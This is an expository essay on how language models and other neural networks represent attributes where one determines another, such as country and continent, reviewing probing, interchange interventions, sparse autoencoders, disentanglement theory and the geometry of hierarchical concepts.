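# How neural networks represent attributes that determine one another, and whether those attributes should be kept separate

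## Attributes that determine one another, and how they are read inside a network

Anyone who knows that Lyon is in France can work out that it is in Europe, but someone who knows only that it is in Europe cannot work out the country. Many pairs of attributes are related in this way. For example, every dog is a mammal, and every tennis player is an athlete.

Language models, neural networks that learn to continue text, also handle such attributes. Their designers choose how they learn but do not specify what they learn, so finding out takes separate research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Much of interpretability tries to split a network's internal state into pieces that each represent one attribute. This is difficult for country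 and continent. Because the country determines the continent, it is not obvious what a separate piece for the continent would add, or what should happen to the continent when a researcher changes the country in the network's internal state.

### Determination and correlation

One attribute determines another when each value of the first corresponds to exactly one value of the second. For example, country determines continent if there is a function *f* such that continent = *f*(country) for every city. The country is then the specific attribute, or child, and the continent is the general attribute, or parent, also called the *determined attribute*. Continent does not determine country, because *f* maps many countries to the same continent.

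Correlation is weaker than entailment, and *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that many later studies use, shows the difference. *RAVEL* tests whether interpretability methods can separate attributes that depend on one another in different ways. The largest part of the dataset covers 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Country entails continent, but not the reverse. Timezone only predicts country. The label "Asia/Shanghai" makes China an excellent guess, but two countries can share a timezone. Latitude and longitude are largely unrelated, but they share a range of values, so "41" alone could be either.

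Most of the timezone names in the dataset begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai" and "Europe/Moscow". So although timezone only predicts the country, it comes close to specifying the continent, because of how the answers are worded rather than because of geography.

Real determination has exceptions too. Russia and Turkey each lie on two continents, and Cayenne is a French city in South America, so even a place in France is not always in Europe. Determination also depends on the classification scheme. Huang and colleagues list six continents. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses five because it treats the Americas as one. It also gives every place exactly one parent, so it cannot put a country on two continents. The ordinary text a network learns from probably uses several such schemes.

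### A world of four countries

Suppose there are only four countries (France, Germany, Japan and China) and two continents (Europe and Asia), with no overseas territories. There are eight combinations of country and continent, but only four can occur because each country is in only one continent.

| Country | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| France | occurs | impossible |
| Germany | occurs | impossible |
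| Japan | impossible | occurs |
| China | impossible | occurs |

This dependence can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all four countries are equally common, a city's country carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits and its continent carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The continent adds 0 bits once the country is known, so the two attributes together carry 2 bits. Two independent attributes of the same sizes would carry 3 bits and fill all eight cells. If only the continent is known, the country still adds 1 bit.

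Determination differs from correlation in that it leaves zero uncertainty. A clue such as the style of the street signs might point to the right continent nine times in ten, which would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A better clue would leave less, but as long as it can be wrong, some uncertainty remains and no combination in the table is ruled out.

Changes to the two attributes are also asymmetric. Moving a city to a new continent always changes its country, but moving it to a new country changes its continent in only eight of the twelve possible moves in this world. The other four (France to Germany, Japan to China, and the reverse of each) stay on the same continent. The attributes also differ in how fully they specify a change. "Make this French city Japanese" determines the new continent, whereas "Make this French city Asian" leaves open whether the city is now in Japan or China.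 Choosing between them requires the 1 bit that the continent does not supply.

### How researchers read and change a network

As a language model processes a prompt, it produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, at each layer and word position. Llama 2 7B, the model Huang and colleagues tested, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A single number seldom stands for a single thing. Barez and colleagues describe how one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated, so researchers have turned to combinations of neurons.

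The simplest combination is a *direction*, a vector in the space of activations along which an attribute can be read or changed. The reading along a direction **u** is its dot product with the activation **h**, and adding a multiple of **u** to **h** changes that reading. For example, if **h** = (3, 1) and **u** = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding 2**u** changes the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading to 4.6. It also raises the reading along a second direction, **v** = (1, 0), from 3 to 4.2, because the two directions are not at right angles. If **u** stood for continent and **v** for country, editing the continent this way would also change the reading for country.

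The linear representation hypothesis is the view that networks encode concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list cases it does not fit, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces.

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict an attribute from activations. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and tested them on cities that the probes had not seen. The probes predicted the right continent 96% of the time and the right country 78% of the time, a gap to be expected because six continents are easier to tell apart than 158 countries. The success with continents is weak evidence that the network represents continents separately, because a probe for a determined attribute would be expected to do well even if the network represented only the more specific attribute. Suppose that a network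 in the four-country world had one direction for each country and none for continents. A probe could add the readings for Japan and China, subtract those for France and Germany, and get the continent right every time.

Gurnee and Tegmark decoded the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's activations and described the result as the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on their 39,585 places and found that the probe was mostly reading which country a place is in. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% of the variation in longitude. When Barenholtz removed everything that linearly tracks country from the activations, the share of variation the coordinate probe explained fell from 88% to 1% or less. A new probe trained on what remained could still order places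 within a country to some degree, so the activations do contain a little more information than the country alone. Barenholtz also recovered about half of the variation from static word vectors, which record only which words occur together in text and involve no processing of the prompt.

Probes mainly show that information is present. To learn whether a network relies on it, researchers have to interfere. In an *interchange intervention* they replace part of the activation on one input with the same part from another input and see which answers change. Huang and colleagues give this example. The model processes "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the part of the activation thought to carry the continent. The model then processes "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher overwrites that part with the recorded one. For a single direction **u** of length 1, the new activation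 is

**h**(new) = **h**(Paris) + [**u**·**h**(Tokyo) − **u**·**h**(Paris)] **u**,

which gives Paris the reading that Tokyo had along **u** and leaves everything at right angles to **u** alone. In practice the part may span dozens or hundreds of directions. If the model now answers "Asia", the part carries the continent. The researcher then repeats the swap on "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the part does not carry the language.

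*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the same task as changing one of continent, country and language while leaving the others alone. Keeping the language fixed when the continent changes is reasonable, since people can speak French in Asia, but keeping the country fixed can produce an impossible combination. A network that gives "Asia" as the continent of Paris and "France" as its country meets the task's requirement, even though its answers fall in one of the four impossible cells of the table.

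Probes and interchange interventions both start from an attribute that the researcher has picked. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second, smaller model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

**h** ≈ *D***z**,

where the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions and nearly all the entries of **z** are zero. The training objective penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and also penalises large entries in **z**, which pushes most of them to zero. One entry of the dictionary is a *latent*. The autoencoder that Huang and colleagues trained had 16,384 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers. Researchers name a latent afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is active: "France", say, or "European city". The preference for few active latents is awkward for determined attributes, since a latent for France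 can take over the content of "Europe" and leave the general latent silent, which researchers call feature absorption.

### What "faithful" can mean

People who want a faithful representation of country and continent may want any of three things, and the word hides the difference.

They may want a match with the world. A representation is faithful in this sense if it puts Lyon in France and in Europe and rules out a French city in Asia. They may instead want a description that matches what the network stores, including its mistakes, and Sakata and colleagues show how much such a description can differ from the world. They fitted a separate linear map for each step up the hierarchy (city to country, country to region, region to continent) and used the maps to predict chains of parents from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. For Leping, a city in China, the predicted chain was India, Eastern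 Asia, Asia. The country is wrong and the levels above it are right, so the chain describes no possible place, since India is not in Eastern Asia. Nothing in the method forces the levels to agree. Correcting the chain to fit geography would make it a less accurate record of what the maps found.

Or they may want a match with how the network uses what it stores. Two networks might give identical answers about every city, even though one recalls the continent directly from the city's name and the other first recalls the country, then looks up its continent. Both networks may hold the country and the continent in their activations, so probes for either attribute would succeed on both. Only an intervention can distinguish them. Replacing the country partway through the computation changes the second network's answer about the continent but not the first's.

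The information a probe can read from a network's activations can differ from the information the network uses to answer. Sakata and colleagues measured both with two scores. The first is how often their directions identify the right parent, and the second is how often subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's makes the new parent the more probable answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.89 and 0.65 for persons and 0.52 and 0.35 for research topics. The scores have different criteria for success, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives clearer evidence from image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations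 at those positions, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a sparse autoencoder, where the latents that a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those to which the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds the distinction between the network and the world into its account of representation. On this account, an internal part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in doing its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. Because of the third condition, a network that represents Leping as being in India misrepresents Leping, and a faithful account of that network has to report the mistake. Geography alone therefore can't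 establish what happens inside a network. A place's country nearly always determines its continent, but we have to examine the network to find out whether it links the two.

### Three positions

There are three main views of what a good representation of such attributes looks like. *Strict disentanglement* gives each attribute its own part of the representation, which a researcher can change without changing any other attribute. *Nesting* builds the specific attribute from the general one, so the representation of France is that of Europe plus whatever distinguishes France from its neighbours. The third view uses *separate variables joined by a rule*. Country and continent each have their own part of the representation, and a function computes the continent from the country, so changing the country also changes the continent when the rule requires it.

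## The case for keeping every attribute separate

One argument for strict disentanglement is that when two attributes share one part of a representation, reading that part can give the wrong value for both. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use foot length and body height as their example. Taller people tend to have longer feet, so a network that learns from pictures of people may store both attributes as a single number for size. Suppose this number is the average of the two, each measured in standard deviations from the mean. A tall person with small feet, at +1 and −1, gets a size of 0. Anyone monitoring the network through this number would wrongly conclude that the person's height and foot length are both average.

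If one number encodes both a person's height and foot length, editing is also harder, because neither attribute can be changed alone. Träuble and colleagues argue that a good model should be able to represent such a change even if the training data rarely contain it. They also argue on grounds of fairness that if a decision must not depend on a protected attribute such as sex, it cannot safely use a part of the representation that mixes sex with something relevant. In their experiments, a measure of unfairness rose with the correlation between the protected attribute and the one to be predicted.

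Separate parts can also be recombined. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, give the example of a chair on a beach, which people understand at once even if they have never seen one. Six attributes with ten values each have only 60 values in total but form a million combinations. A model with a reliable part for each attribute might handle every combination after training on a small fraction of them. Brady and colleagues point out that separation does not guarantee this, because the parts must also keep working in combinations absent from the training data.

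These benefits explain the appeal of *RAVEL*, the main test of this position on language models. The definitions the position relies on predate *RAVEL*, and most come from work on images.

### Factors that vary independently

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave the classic statement of this goal in *Representation Learning*. Light sources, shapes and materials interact to produce an image, and a good representation would separate these *factors of variation*. They assume that the factors "tend to change independently of each other" and that only a few change from one moment to the next. They recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding little, because it is hard to know which factors later tasks will need.

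Their list of assumptions about the world also includes a hierarchy, in which people define more abstract concepts in terms of less abstract ones. Continent and country fit this hierarchy but not the assumption of independent change.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) distinguishes two definitions that later researchers used. Under the first, changing one dimension of the representation (one of its numbers) changes only one factor. Under the second, changing one factor changes only one dimension. No representation can meet the first definition for country and continent, because a dimension for the continent would have to change a city's continent without changing its country. The second is too easy to meet, because the continent never changes alone, so the definition doesn't constrain how the network represents it.

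Researchers turned the goal into a training method with the *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Training penalises lists whose distribution departs from a reference distribution, usually one in which the numbers are independent. The β-VAE puts an adjustable weight on this penalty. Two other variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise the *total correlation*, which is zero only when the numbers are independent:

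TC = *H*(*z*₁) + … + *H*(*z*ₙ) − *H*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ),

where *H* is the information in bits. For a country code and a continent code in the four-country world, the total correlation is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit. A representation that stores both attributes exactly, each in its own part, always incurs this penalty, so training for independence works against it.

### The impossibility theorem

Even when the factors are independent, their independence is not enough to identify them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. For any such list of factors **z**, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(**z**) has the same distribution as **z**, although every entry of *f*(**z**) depends on every entry of **z**.

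The simplest case is a rotation. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, then so do (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. The same data could therefore have come from either pair. A method that learns from the data alone returns the same representation either way, and a representation that separates the first pair must mix the second. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this result holds even with infinite data, but that it does not account for any structure real data may have. Labels, or suitable assumptions about the model and the data, can still single out one pair.

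Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They did not find that more disentangled representations helped models learn later tasks from fewer examples. This weakens the practical case, since easier learning was one of the promised benefits.

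### Factors as separate symmetries

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) define factors by the changes one can make to the world, without relying on statistics. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of moving and enlarging an object, which are separate kinds of change because moving it doesn't affect its size and enlarging it doesn't affect its position.

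The formal version uses *groups*, which are sets of reversible changes that one can carry out one after another. Suppose the changes to the world form a group *G* that splits into independent subgroups, *G* = *G*₁ × … × *G*ₙ. Let *f* be the map from states of the world to representations. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Each change *g* in *G* has a counterpart that acts on representations.
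2. Changing the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it and then applying the counterpart, so *f*(*g*·*w*) = *g*·*f*(*w*) for every state *w*.
3. The space of representations is a product *Z*₁ × … × *Z*ₙ, and the changes in *G*ᵢ affect only *Z*ᵢ.

A part *Z*ᵢ may have many dimensions, which suits language models, where an attribute may span hundreds of directions.

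The definition also rules out some intuitive splits. For example, an object's rotations about three axes do not split into three independent subgroups, because turning the object 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order. Higgins and colleagues conclude that all the rotations belong in one part.

Country and continent fail for another reason. Suppose one part held the country, another held the continent, and each had its own group of changes. Some change in the continent group would turn (France, Europe) into (France, Asia). The second condition requires that result to represent some state of the world, but there is no state in which France is in Asia.

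### The missing cells

The statistical definition fails because of the same gap. If country and continent were independent, the pair (France, Asia) would have probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛ in the four-country world, but its actual probability is 0. A generator that drew the two attributes independently would produce an impossible city half the time. The gap grows with the number of parents. The 158 countries and six continents in *RAVEL* make 948 combinations, and only one in six occurs if we ignore the few countries that span continents.

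Recombination also loses its value when one attribute determines another. Brady and colleagues define it as success on every combination of values that a model has seen separately. Combining a chair with a beach gives a new scene, but the new combinations of country and continent are all impossible places.

Brady and colleagues also offer a way to tell one concept from two. A car can move without altering the street, but the front half of a car cannot move without the back half if it is to remain a car. By this test, country and continent look more like two halves of one concept, a place. Giving the place a single part of the representation would respect the definitions, but we would lose the ability to monitor the continent separately, which made strict disentanglement attractive.

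### Recoding the country

A better reply from defenders of strict disentanglement is that country was the wrong factor to choose. One of the country's 2 bits gives the continent, and the other identifies the country within that continent. If the second factor holds only the latter bit, it no longer overlaps with the continent factor.

| Country | Continent code | Position within continent |
|---|---|---|
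| France | 0 (Europe) | 0 |
| Germany | 0 (Europe) | 1 |
| Japan | 1 (Asia) | 0 |
| China | 1 (Asia) | 1 |

All four combinations occur, and the two codes are independent, so their total correlation is zero. They also meet the symmetry-based definition, because one change swaps the continents and keeps the position, another swaps the positions and keeps the continent, and applying the two in either order gives the same result.

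The second code, however, has no natural meaning. It groups France with Japan by giving both a 0, but exchanging the codes of Japan and China would group France with China, and the codes would be just as independent. Nothing in geography favours either pairing. A monitor on the second code would report "France or Japan", which is not an attribute anyone wanted to track. Setting the continent code of a French city to Asia would make the city Japanese under one pairing and Chinese under the other, so the result of an edit also depends on how the countries happened to be numbered.

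Requiring the codes to be independent does not guarantee that one of them will represent the continent. Four countries can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by continent, by pairing France with Japan, or by pairing France with China. Any two of these divisions give independent 1-bit codes that together identify the country. If a method chose the last two, neither code alone would carry any information about the continent. This is a small, discrete counterpart of the problem that Locatello and colleagues identified for continuous factors.

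The problem gets worse with more countries. Two continents of ten countries each allow 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair countries across continents. If the continents have different numbers of countries, the grid has gaps again. For example, adding Italy to the four-country world requires a third position in Europe with no Asian counterpart, so only five of the six combinations of continent and position occur.

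Recoding works when the remaining detail means the same thing under every parent. *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2021) introduces a set of images in which some details meet this condition and others don't. Each image shows a moon, a star or a ship. Location means the same thing for all three, but only moons have a phase, only stars have a sharpness of shine, and only ships have an angle. One could merge phase, shine and angle into a single variable whose effect depends on the shape, much as the second code does for countries.

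Ross and Doshi-Velez instead allow variables that are active only under a particular parent. For countries, this would mean one switch between France and Germany that exists only in Europe, and another between Japan and China only in Asia. This removes the arbitrary pairing, but moving a French city to Asia now activates a switch that has no setting, so the editor must still choose between Japan and China. The country's part is also no longer separate from the continent's, since the continent determines which switch exists. Ross and Doshi-Velez leave open which layout is more natural, and their main scores count merged and separate variables as equally good.

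### Relaxing the definition

Causal representation learning accounts for dependence between factors by modelling which ones influence which. Other researchers still aim for separate parts but try to weaken the assumption of independence.

Träuble and colleagues first measured how much correlation harms the standard methods, in a study of 4,260 models. They proved that if the true factors are correlated and the model's reference distribution treats its codes as independent, a model that fits the data perfectly must mix the factors. In one experiment, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. The entanglement score for this pair was 0.08 without the correlation and 0.38 at the strongest correlation, where the median for the uncorrelated pairs was 0.09.

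Träuble and colleagues then tried two remedies. Correcting the trained models with 100 labelled examples lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better and often produced perfect disentanglement. To build each pair, they resampled one factor from the values that were plausible given the other. This works for attributes that are only correlated, but it cannot vary an attribute that the other one determines. Once the country is fixed, for example, only one continent is possible, so the two examples would be identical.

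Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require every combination of attribute values to be possible, however rare, but do not require the attributes to be independent. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. Their training method measures the distance from each combination of values to the nearest one that occurs, and penalises the largest such distance.

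The penalty improved disentanglement considerably. On one image dataset where a single factor was correlated with all the others, adding it to a β-VAE raised the median score from 38.0 to 63.5 out of 100. Classifiers trained on the resulting representations also learned better from few examples, which partly answers Locatello and colleagues' doubt about practical benefits. But this method, too, is limited to attributes that are merely correlated. For country and continent, the penalty would treat the absence of French cities in Asia as a flaw to correct. Roth and colleagues also scored their models on uncorrelated test images, and no comparable test set can exist for attributes that determine one another.

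Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replace statistical independence with independent effects on the output. If *f* produces an observation from the factors, then small changes in two different factors must alter the observation in directions at right angles:

(∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ) · (∂*f*/∂*z*ⱼ) = 0 for *i* ≠ *j*.

They prove that a method can recover the factors without labels, up to their order and scale, if all combinations of values are possible and the factors meet a further technical condition on how they act jointly. In 720 models trained on synthetic data, enforcing right angles greatly improved recovery, and it worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. Another experiment removed the feature of the β-VAE that favours right angles but kept the pressure towards independence. The disentanglement score on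 one dataset fell from 0.53 to 0.18, which suggests that independence alone doesn't explain the older methods' successes.

Simon and colleagues seem to supply the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues had called for, although they present their proof as a challenge to the impossibility result. One assumption in the proof is the full grid, so this work, too, covers only correlation. Simon and colleagues defend the full grid with the example of altitude and temperature. High places are usually cold, but someone can heat a room on a mountain. This defense doesn't extend to country and continent, because nobody can change the continent to Asia while keeping the country as France.

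Almudévar and Ortega do without the grid, and theirs is the only one of these definitions that extends to full determination. They accept that a part for one factor will carry information about another when the factors are related. What matters is whether it carries anything beyond what its own factor implies. A part *Z* is *minimal* for a factor *Y* if it contains no information about the input *X* once *Y* is known, and *sufficient* if it contains everything that the input reveals about *Y*:

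*I*(*Z*; *X* | *Y*) = 0 and *I*(*Y*; *X* | *Z*) = 0,

where *I* is the information that two variables share, given the third. A country code and a separate continent code meet both conditions. The country code does reveal the continent, but so does the country itself.

Almudévar and Ortega also turn the two conditions into scores from 0 to 1. They score each part against the factor it matches best and each factor against the part that captures it best, and then take averages. For the four-country world, with country and continent as the factors, their formulas give these results:

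| Parts of the representation | Total correlation | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and continent | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Continent and position within continent | 0 bits | 1 | 0.75 |
| Country only | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |

The recoded version loses points because neither of its parts alone identifies the country. The representation in the last row gets full marks even though it has no separate part for the continent, because the country code determines the continent. This shows a weakness in the scores, which are calculated on the untested assumption that each part matches its own factor. The definition is stricter, because a country code holds 1 bit more information than the continent and so is not minimal for it.

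The experiments show the same weakness when the factors are most dependent. Almudévar and Ortega generate factors with an adjustable degree of dependence, and at the maximum their formula makes all the factors identical. Any mixture of the factors is then the same as any single factor and scores 1, so a perfect score in that case is no evidence of separation.

Their definition also covers only the information that each part carries. It allows both a country code and a continent code, but it does not specify whether editing the country code should change the continent code.

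## The case for nesting the specific inside the general

If the representation of France is built on that of Europe, changing the country also makes any necessary change to the continent. Replacing France with Japan removes Europe too, while replacing France with Germany leaves Europe in place. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out the mathematics of this arrangement and looked for it in two language models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Their theory covers a language model's last step, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next word. It builds on the account of simpler concepts in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023).

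### Which angles mean something

A language model's last layer produces one activation **h** for the text so far. The model also has a fixed vector **γ**(*y*) for every word *y* in its vocabulary. The probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(**h**·**γ**(*y*)), a rule known as the *softmax*. The logarithm of the odds of one word against another is therefore

log [*P*(*y*₁) / *P*(*y*₂)] = **h** · (**γ**(*y*₁) − **γ**(*y*₂)).

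Adding a vector **v** to the activation changes these log odds by **v** · (**γ**(*y*₁) − **γ**(*y*₂)), whatever the text was. If this product is zero for "dog" and "cat", adding **v** does not change how likely "dog" is relative to "cat".

The dot product of an activation with a word vector thus has a definite meaning, but the angle between two word vectors does not. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every activation by (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹, all the dot products between activations and word vectors stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. But *A* might turn the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot favour one version over the other. Anyone who claims that two concepts are at right angles must therefore say which inner product (rule for measuring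 angles) they are using.

Park and colleagues (2023) chose the inner product based on what words mean. They call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Language and sex are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Some combinations of country and continent are impossible, so those concepts are not separable. A *causal inner product* puts causally separable concepts at right angles.

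Solving directly for an inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular would require the directions of too many concepts to be practical. Park and colleagues instead assumed that readings for separable concepts are independent across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly drawn word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They proved that, under this assumption, the inner product must come from the covariance matrix *S* of the word vectors. The proof leaves *d* numbers free in a space of *d* dimensions. They had no principle for choosing these numbers and took the simplest option, in which the inner product of **a** and **b** is **a**ᵀ*S*⁻¹**b**.

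The same choice can be written as a change of coordinates called *whitening*:

**g**(*y*) = *A*(**γ**(*y*) − **m**), with *A*ᵀ*A* = *S*⁻¹,

where **m** is the average word vector. After whitening, the word vectors vary equally in every direction, and the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product. Activations undergo the matching change, so concepts, words and activations all share one space. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still relies on this estimate to judge which concepts are separable.

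Park and colleagues checked the estimate on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb tenses, male and female, and country and capital. Most pairs of concept vectors were nearly at right angles. The main exceptions were groups of related concepts, such as the ten that concern verbs. Adding the male-to-female vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

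### A definition for concepts within concepts

Under the 2023 definition, a vector represents a concept if adding it to any activation makes the concept more probable and leaves all causally separable concepts alone. This definition is too weak for a hierarchy. "Mammal or bird" is not causally separable from "animal or not", because a word that names no animal cannot name a mammal. A vector for "animal" could therefore satisfy the definition even if it also made "bird" more probable relative to "mammal". Park and colleagues argue that such a vector would represent a mixture of concepts.

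They define hierarchy by sets of words. One concept is *subordinate* to another if its words all belong to the other's set, as every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. A choice between two concepts is subordinate to "animal or not" if both options fall on the same side. Their strengthened definition has two conditions. Adding any positive multiple of a concept's vector to any activation must

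1. raise the probability of the concept, and
2. leave the probabilities unchanged within every choice that is causally separable from the concept or subordinate to it.

For Europe, the second condition applies to comparisons between France and Germany, which are both inside, and between Japan and China, which are both outside, but not between France and Japan. Unlike strict disentanglement, nesting allows an edit to the continent to change the country, but the edit must raise Europe without favouring either France or Germany.

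### How a concept gets a length

The two conditions fix more than a direction. Take the words "France" and "Germany" and a direction **u** for Europe. Adding **u** cannot change the odds between the two words, so **u** must have the same dot product with both. The same argument applies to any two words outside Europe. For one word inside and one outside, the first condition requires the odds to rise, so the words inside have the higher dot product, by some amount *b*. Shifting the origin of the word vectors does not affect any probability, and a suitable shift sets the value for outside words to zero:

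**u** · **g**(*y*) = *b* if *y* belongs to the concept, and 0 if it does not.

The words thus determine *b*, which Park and colleagues use as the concept's length. The *vector representation* of the concept is *b***u**. The difference between two concepts, such as "France minus Europe", depends on their lengths as well as their directions.

If the theorem held exactly, "cat" would be just as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues expect training to produce only an approximation, with dot products that scatter around *b* and 0 by amounts that are small compared with *b*.

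The four-country world gives the simplest case. Suppose that whitening has given France, Germany, Japan and China the unit vectors **e**₁ to **e**₄, and that all other words have zeros on these four axes. The direction for France is **e**₁, with *b* = 1, so France = (1, 0, 0, 0). The direction for Europe must have equal products with **e**₁ and **e**₂ and zero products with **e**₃ and **e**₄, so it is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, with *b* = 1/√2. Multiplying the two gives

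Europe = (**e**₁ + **e**₂)/2 = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and likewise
Asia = (**e**₃ + **e**₄)/2 = (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

A category such as "country" then becomes a polytope, a shape with one corner for each value. If the model can produce every probability distribution over the values, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Three values need a triangle rather than a line because moving along a line to make one value more likely would also change the odds between the other two. In the example, the four countries are the corners of a tetrahedron. France and Germany are the ends of one edge and Europe is its midpoint, while Asia is the midpoint of the opposite edge.

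### Hierarchical orthogonality

The main theorem is that a general concept's vector is at right angles to whatever distinguishes a specific concept from it. Park and colleagues call this *hierarchical orthogonality*. For France and Europe,

France = Europe + (France − Europe) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) + (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0),

and the dot product of the two parts is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The proof starts with the vector France − Europe, which raises France by 0.5, lowers Germany by 0.5 and leaves all other words unchanged. It therefore represents the choice between France and the rest of Europe. Because both options lie inside Europe, the strengthened definition implies that adding the vector for Europe cannot affect this choice. Under the causal inner product, concepts that do not affect each other are at right angles, so France − Europe is at right angles to the vector for Europe.

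Three more right angles follow:

- Europe is perpendicular to Germany − France, because 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.
- Europe − Asia is perpendicular to Germany − France, so the contrast between continents is perpendicular to the contrast between countries within one.
- Successive steps down the hierarchy are perpendicular. If a top-level concept covers all four countries, its vector is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The step from there to Europe is (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and its product with France − Europe is 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.

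The 2023 definition of the inner product is not enough for the last step of the proof. It puts causally separable concepts at right angles, but the choice between France and the rest of Europe is not causally separable from "Europe or not", so the theorem can fail. Suppose the word vectors for France and Germany were 60° apart, at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). The rules for direction and length would give France = (0.75, −0.43) and Europe = (0.75, 0.43). Both would have the required effects on the odds between words, but the inner product of Europe with France − Europe would be about −0.38, rather than the 0 that a right angle requires. Whether the right angles exist in a real model therefore depends on whether whitening yields a suitable inner product, which can only be determined by measurement.

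### What nesting means for edits

In the four-country world, each entry of a vector is how much adding that vector raises the log odds of one country against words that are not countries. We can measure a vector's effect on Europe by taking its dot product with the Europe vector and dividing by the Europe vector's squared length, 0.5, so that adding the Europe vector itself has an effect of 1.

| Vector added | France | Germany | Japan | China | Reading for Europe |
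|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Germany − France | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France − Japan | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| France − Japan, without its Europe − Asia component | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding France raises Europe by the full amount, because the vector for France contains the vector for Europe. Adding Europe raises France and Germany equally. These two effects reproduce the asymmetry of entailment. Moving from France to Germany leaves Europe unchanged, while moving from Japan to France raises Europe by 1 and lowers Asia by 1. All twelve moves between countries give the correct result.

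The last row shows what happens when someone insists on a country vector that has no effect on the continent. The move from Japan to France is (1, 0, −1, 0). Its dot product with Europe − Asia, which is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and has length 1, is also 1. Removing that component leaves

(1, 0, −1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) = (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

This vector no longer affects the continent, but it no longer leads to France either, because it raises China as much as France and lowers Germany as much as Japan. It is in effect the arbitrary code for position within a continent that came from recoding the country, this time with France paired with China. Starting from China instead of Japan would have paired France with Japan. Strict disentanglement thus removes part of what identifies a country.

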